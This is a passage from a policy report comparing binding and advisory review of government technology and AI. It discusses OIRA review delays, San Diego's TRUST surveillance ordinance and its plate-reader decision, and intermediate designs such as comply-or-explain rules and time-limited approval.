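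Some of the staff Copeland interviewed linked the longer reviews of 2011 and 2012 to concerns from the Executive Office, which serves the president. Shaffer (2013), in *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting*, an article for an environmental group, blames election-year politics. Neither source was neutral, since the staff had rules waiting for approval and the environmental group wanted stronger regulation. Still, a president's office has obvious reasons to care about when an unpopular rule comes out.

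Delays can do serious harm. A proposed rule on workers' exposure to silica, a dust that causes lung disease, waited more than two and a half years, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *ACUS's final statement on OIRA Is weak tea*. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation and thought ACUS's response far too mild. In its final statement, *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review*, ACUS continued to support presidential review but urged OIRA to meet its deadlines whenever possible. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* notes that Howard Shelanski, who became OIRA's head in 2013, called reducing long reviews a top priority. The figures above end in mid-2013, so they show how slow a binding reviewer can become but not how long OIRA takes today.

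OIRA seldom needs to send a rule back. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists monthly counts that total 154 completed reviews in the last three months of 2024, with no rules returned. OIRA cleared 127 rules (82%) with changes and only six without. Agencies withdrew ten, and the other 11 were listed separately under statutory or court deadlines. The counts don't show whether a change was important or who asked for it. These months were also the end of an administration, when agencies might withdraw rules for political reasons.

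The comparison with AI is strongest on the queue for review and the influence of politicians close to the reviewer. It is weaker on what a reviewer can know. OIRA can read the whole text of a rule before anyone has to obey it, but nobody can know in advance how caseworkers will treat a system's flags. The effects of delay also differ. Delaying a safety rule leaves workers exposed, whereas delaying the AI system for benefits leaves caseworkers deciding claims without it, which could be better or worse for claimants.

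### San Diego's surveillance ordinance

San Diego, California, is a closer comparison because its elected council decides on individual technologies, much as the public or an elected body would approve government algorithms under Green's proposal. The city began installing streetlights with cameras in 2016, and police started using the footage without the public's knowledge. In August 2022 the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, which covers tools such as licence-plate readers, facial recognition and software that forecasts crime.

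The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) describes the process:

1. The department that wants a technology holds a public meeting in every council district where it will use it.
2. It sends the Privacy Advisory Board a report on the technology's impact and a proposed policy for its use.
3. The board has 90 days to support the proposal, suggest changes, object or take no position. If the board does nothing, the department can go to the council without its advice.
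4. The council can approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights and liberties, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
5. The department reports every year, and the council can keep, change or withdraw its approval.

San Diego therefore uses both kinds of review. The board advises, and the council's vote binds the department.

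The ordinance gave departments one year to get existing technologies approved. The board didn't meet until March 2023, and departments found more than 300 technologies that met the definition, including software for email newsletters (KPBS, 2023). The City of San Diego estimated that each technology would take about six months and need nine community meetings. By July 2023 no existing technology had reached the council, which voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026 (KPBS, 2023). Departments could keep using them in the meantime.

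The council then narrowed the ordinance. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council to consider sweeping changes to surveillance technology ordinance* (2024), Mayor Todd Gloria argued that it could "grind our city operations to a halt", while privacy advocates thought his changes would hide too much. Gloria also wanted to cut the board's review time from 90 days to 60, but the council refused after board members testified that this would be unworkable (KPBS, 2024). Their objection is understandable, since Government Technology describes the board as a volunteer panel.

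San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) excludes ordinary office software, fixed security cameras that protect city property, several police databases, and software that police use to analyse data from approved or exempt tools. The last exclusion matters most for AI because the council might approve a camera without ever reviewing the software that later searches its footage. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera voted against the changes partly because such software could make an approved tool much more powerful.

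The council eventually approved policies for 54 police technologies, including licence-plate readers, in one night in December 2025, according to Times of San Diego (2025). Members discussed them for more than two hours, an average of just over two minutes per policy, but concentrated on the plate readers. In July 2026, two months before the extended deadline, 24 technologies in about 11 departments still had to go to the board, and staff were still preparing the documents (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026)). The council had removed many items from the definition, so the fall from 300 to 24 doesn't mean that 276 reviews were completed.

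### How the council withdrew an approval

The plate readers show how the binding vote worked after launch. KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the council left the $2 million contract with the supplier, Flock Safety, in the budget. In November the council voted unanimously to withdraw authorisation.

News had broken that police investigating one of their own officers had used the cameras to track him and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had a relationship. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* reports that two lawsuits had also claimed that plate searches misidentified people, leading to two wrongful arrests in one case and a police shooting in the other. The council brought its annual review forward from December. The mayor, who had strongly supported the cameras, promised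 not to veto the result (KPBS's *Mayor Gloria says he won't veto if council cancels Flock contract Monday* (2026)).

The police denied misusing the system. They told the council that the system's 500 cameras had helped them make 706 arrests since 2023, and that they audited searches every week. When Elo-Rivera asked why nobody had told the council that police could track people who weren't suspects, the police chief said he did not know. The ordinance excludes technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees, but the woman was a member of the public.

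The cameras also stayed up after the vote. They were tied to a separate streetlight contract, so the city first had to reach an agreement with Flock on removing them, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

This is a useful test of binding review because the council overruled a department that wanted to keep its tool. However, the council decides whether to allow surveillance, and the ordinance has no rule on how carefully officers must check a plate match. If the lawsuits succeed, they may show that officers' checks failed after the council had approved the tool. Councillors also answer to voters, unlike members of an expert committee.

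### What binding review can add

Binding review's clearest advantage is that it can stop a system when the agency disagrees. San Diego's police chief publicly opposed losing the cameras, but the council removed his authority to use them. The Dutch court ended SyRI without the ministry's consent. An advisory committee that objected to Robodebt would have faced officials who had already continued with the scheme despite legal advice against it.

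Advisers can also stop a project if the agency is willing to listen. Objections from the West Midlands committee helped to end a flawed violence prediction model, and all of the first dozen projects that went to the New South Wales committee needed changes to pass. OIRA has binding power, but it also usually gets changes without rejecting anything. The figures from New South Wales and OIRA don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that most review works through revision. If so, whether a review is binding matters mainly when persuasion fails, and no government covered here has counted those cases.

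Binding review could also make oversight more consistent across agencies. US agencies classify their own AI systems, and Veterans Affairs counts a far larger share of its systems as high-impact than Health and Human Services does. Some of this difference reflects the departments' different work, but no one with authority over both is required to compare their classifications and correct them.

Legal force alone doesn't guarantee consistency. Canada has a common questionnaire, but each department answers it for itself. San Diego's council let the police keep their plate readers in June, then withdrew permission five months later. The council had since learned something important, so the change may have been sensible, but the police could not have predicted it from the ordinance's three tests. Consistent treatment needs common standards and published decisions, and an advisory body could help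 with both. There is no direct evidence that agencies under binding AI review receive more consistent decisions.

The third claim, that binding review resists pressure to deploy, has the weakest support. A reviewer can face the same pressure as the agency. The Pentagon's Deputy Secretary supervises the office responsible for fielding autonomous systems and can also waive the review of those systems. In San Diego, the mayor and a majority of the council supported the plate readers for years despite organised opposition. Pressure can also slow a reviewer down, and some agency staff said this happened at OIRA before the 2012 election.

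The important factor seems to be whether the reviewer gains from the system's success or failure. The court in the SyRI case had no programme to deliver. A binding committee whose chair also had to speed up AI adoption could approve a weak check by a caseworker more readily than an independent adviser would. A department could then use that approval as a defence.

### What advisory review can protect

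The usual argument for advisory review is that it is faster, because the department can set its own timetable. OIRA's average review times in 2012 and 2013 show how quickly a queue can grow when agencies have to wait for an answer. But most of San Diego's backlog formed before the council voted on anything. Departments had to write reports, hold meetings and wait for the advisory board, which would have taken just as long if the council's final vote had been advisory.

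A required review can be slow even when its result isn't binding. A department that had to consult the Australian Government's committee might wait weeks for its next meeting. The number of cases and the preparation each one needs affect speed as much as the legal force of the result. San Diego's amended ordinance requires staff to send the board at least one existing technology a month. At that minimum pace, the 24 remaining technologies would take two years, and the original 300 would have taken 25 years.

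The council's decision to make approval compulsory had one drawback, because missing the deadline would have exposed every department at once to the threat of having to stop. The council responded by extending the deadline and narrowing the ordinance. An overloaded advisory scheme would probably have left more systems without advice, which would have drawn less attention but hardly been safer.

Binding review can also allow exceptions for emergencies. San Diego's staff may temporarily use an unapproved technology if someone faces death or serious injury, or if significant property damage is imminent. They must report this to the council and the board immediately, stop when the emergency ends, and normally return the equipment within 30 days unless they start the review process. A hurricane might justify a similar exception for the benefits system, but a growing backlog of claims probably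 wouldn't.

Candour is harder to measure. Officials may tell an adviser about a weakness that they would hide from someone who could cancel their project. Developers told the West Midlands committee about their violence model's low accuracy, whereas the Robodebt proposal went to cabinet without the lawyers' warning. These examples fit the argument, but they involve different people and projects, and the West Midlands committee often lacked information. A proper test would compare what similar agencies disclose to an adviser with what they disclose to a body that can block them.

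OIRA's informal reviews suggest that binding review can also move negotiations out of public view. If formal submission starts a clock and leads to a binding decision, both sides have a reason to settle their differences beforehand. The rule may improve, but outsiders can't easily see what the reviewer changed. A benefits department could agree with a regulator to drop a plan for automatic refusals before filing any papers, and claimants would never learn of the plan.

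Supporters of advisory review also say that it keeps responsibility clear, because a department can't blame a committee that only gave advice. But Robodebt continued for years even though one department was responsible for it, because knowing whom to blame doesn't help claimants unless somebody can hold that department to account.

The public can also have a remedy when a department breaks the rules after approval. San Diego's ordinance lets people sue the city if it uses surveillance technology on them in material violation of the ordinance or a policy the council approved. Successful claimants receive at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The city first has 30 days to correct the violation, and doing so gives it a defence. Someone whom the police tracked within the rules would have no claim under this section.

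The last argument is that agencies have less reason to under-rate risk when a high rating leads only to advice. If Level IV requires a vote by ministers, a Canadian department has a motive to rate a system at Level III instead. The early lack of senior reviews at the Pentagon could fit this pattern, but there are other explanations.

US civilian agencies provide good evidence against assuming that advisory review reduces the incentive to choose a lower classification. OMB doesn't approve their systems, yet agencies reclassified some of them before the April deadline. Whether or not those changes were justified, the work required for high-impact systems was enough to make a lower classification attractive. An advisory body would reduce that incentive only if referral also involved little work. Having someone else check the classification would address the problem more directly.

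### Designs in between

A comply-or-explain rule requires an agency to follow advice or explain publicly why it didn't, so the agency can't ignore the advice without telling anyone. In the West Midlands, for example, the rule would fill the gap in the public record of how the police respond to their ethics committee. It would add little delay, and the chief constable would still decide whether to follow the committee's advice.

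An agency can also publish a weak reason for not complying. The benefits department might explain, perhaps truthfully, that it can't afford caseworkers, and continue to wrongly refuse people. An agency may also leave out a reason it owes the public, as Homeland Security's inventory showed. A comply-or-explain rule therefore needs someone who will notice a missing or weak explanation and can take it further. San Diego uses a stronger version. Its board can't stop the police, but the council can, and it must consider any recommendation from the board before it votes.

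Requiring approval only above a threshold keeps the number of reviews manageable. A committee that met every six weeks and reviewed five systems at each meeting would need about ten years to review the roughly 430 high-impact uses in US civilian agencies. It could review the 40 most serious in a year.

One mitigation point can move the benefits system from Canada's Level III to Level II, even though its caseworkers catch no more errors than before. Agencies have the strongest reason to adjust their answers when a system is close to the threshold, so a central body could examine a random sample of systems just below it. Letting the central body change ratings would also help. Neither measure would find a system that the agency had never recorded.

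Time-limited approval addresses the lack of evidence before launch. The reviewer might give the benefits department a 12-month permission that would expire unless the department showed how many wrong flags its caseworkers had caught. The reviewer would then have data from real claims when it made its second decision.

San Diego's annual review does not go this far. A policy the council has approved remains in force until the council changes it, so the technology stays in use if the council does nothing. The rule is stricter for technology the city already had when the ordinance took effect. If the council doesn't authorise that technology within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it until the review is finished.

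An expiry date doesn't guarantee a careful renewal. US Chief AI Officers recertify their own waivers each year. San Diego's council kept dozens of police technologies at the same meeting where it rejected the plate readers, perhaps because the technologies it kept worked well or perhaps because nobody had time to examine them. A department can also come to depend on a system within a year. If it has moved its experienced caseworkers to other jobs, the reviewer may hesitate to let the permission lapse.

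A power to suspend a system after launch avoids delaying every new project. EU regulators will have this power for high-risk AI, and San Diego's council used a similar one in November 2026. It suits problems that appear only in practice, such as caseworkers who read every claim at first but later accept the system's flags without checking them.

People may be harmed before anyone uses the power, and someone must first discover the harm. San Diego's council acted after a journalist revealed how police had used the cameras, although the police said they audited searches every week. A benefits regulator would need case files, regular statistics and complaints from claimants to avoid relying on a similar chance discovery.

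Suspension also requires a way to continue the service. Suppose a regulator stops automatic refusals for three months and orders caseworkers to decide every flagged claim. About 2,500 claims would need a human decision, which at ten minutes each would take more than 400 hours. If the department no longer has staff trained to do this, entitled claimants will have to wait for their money.
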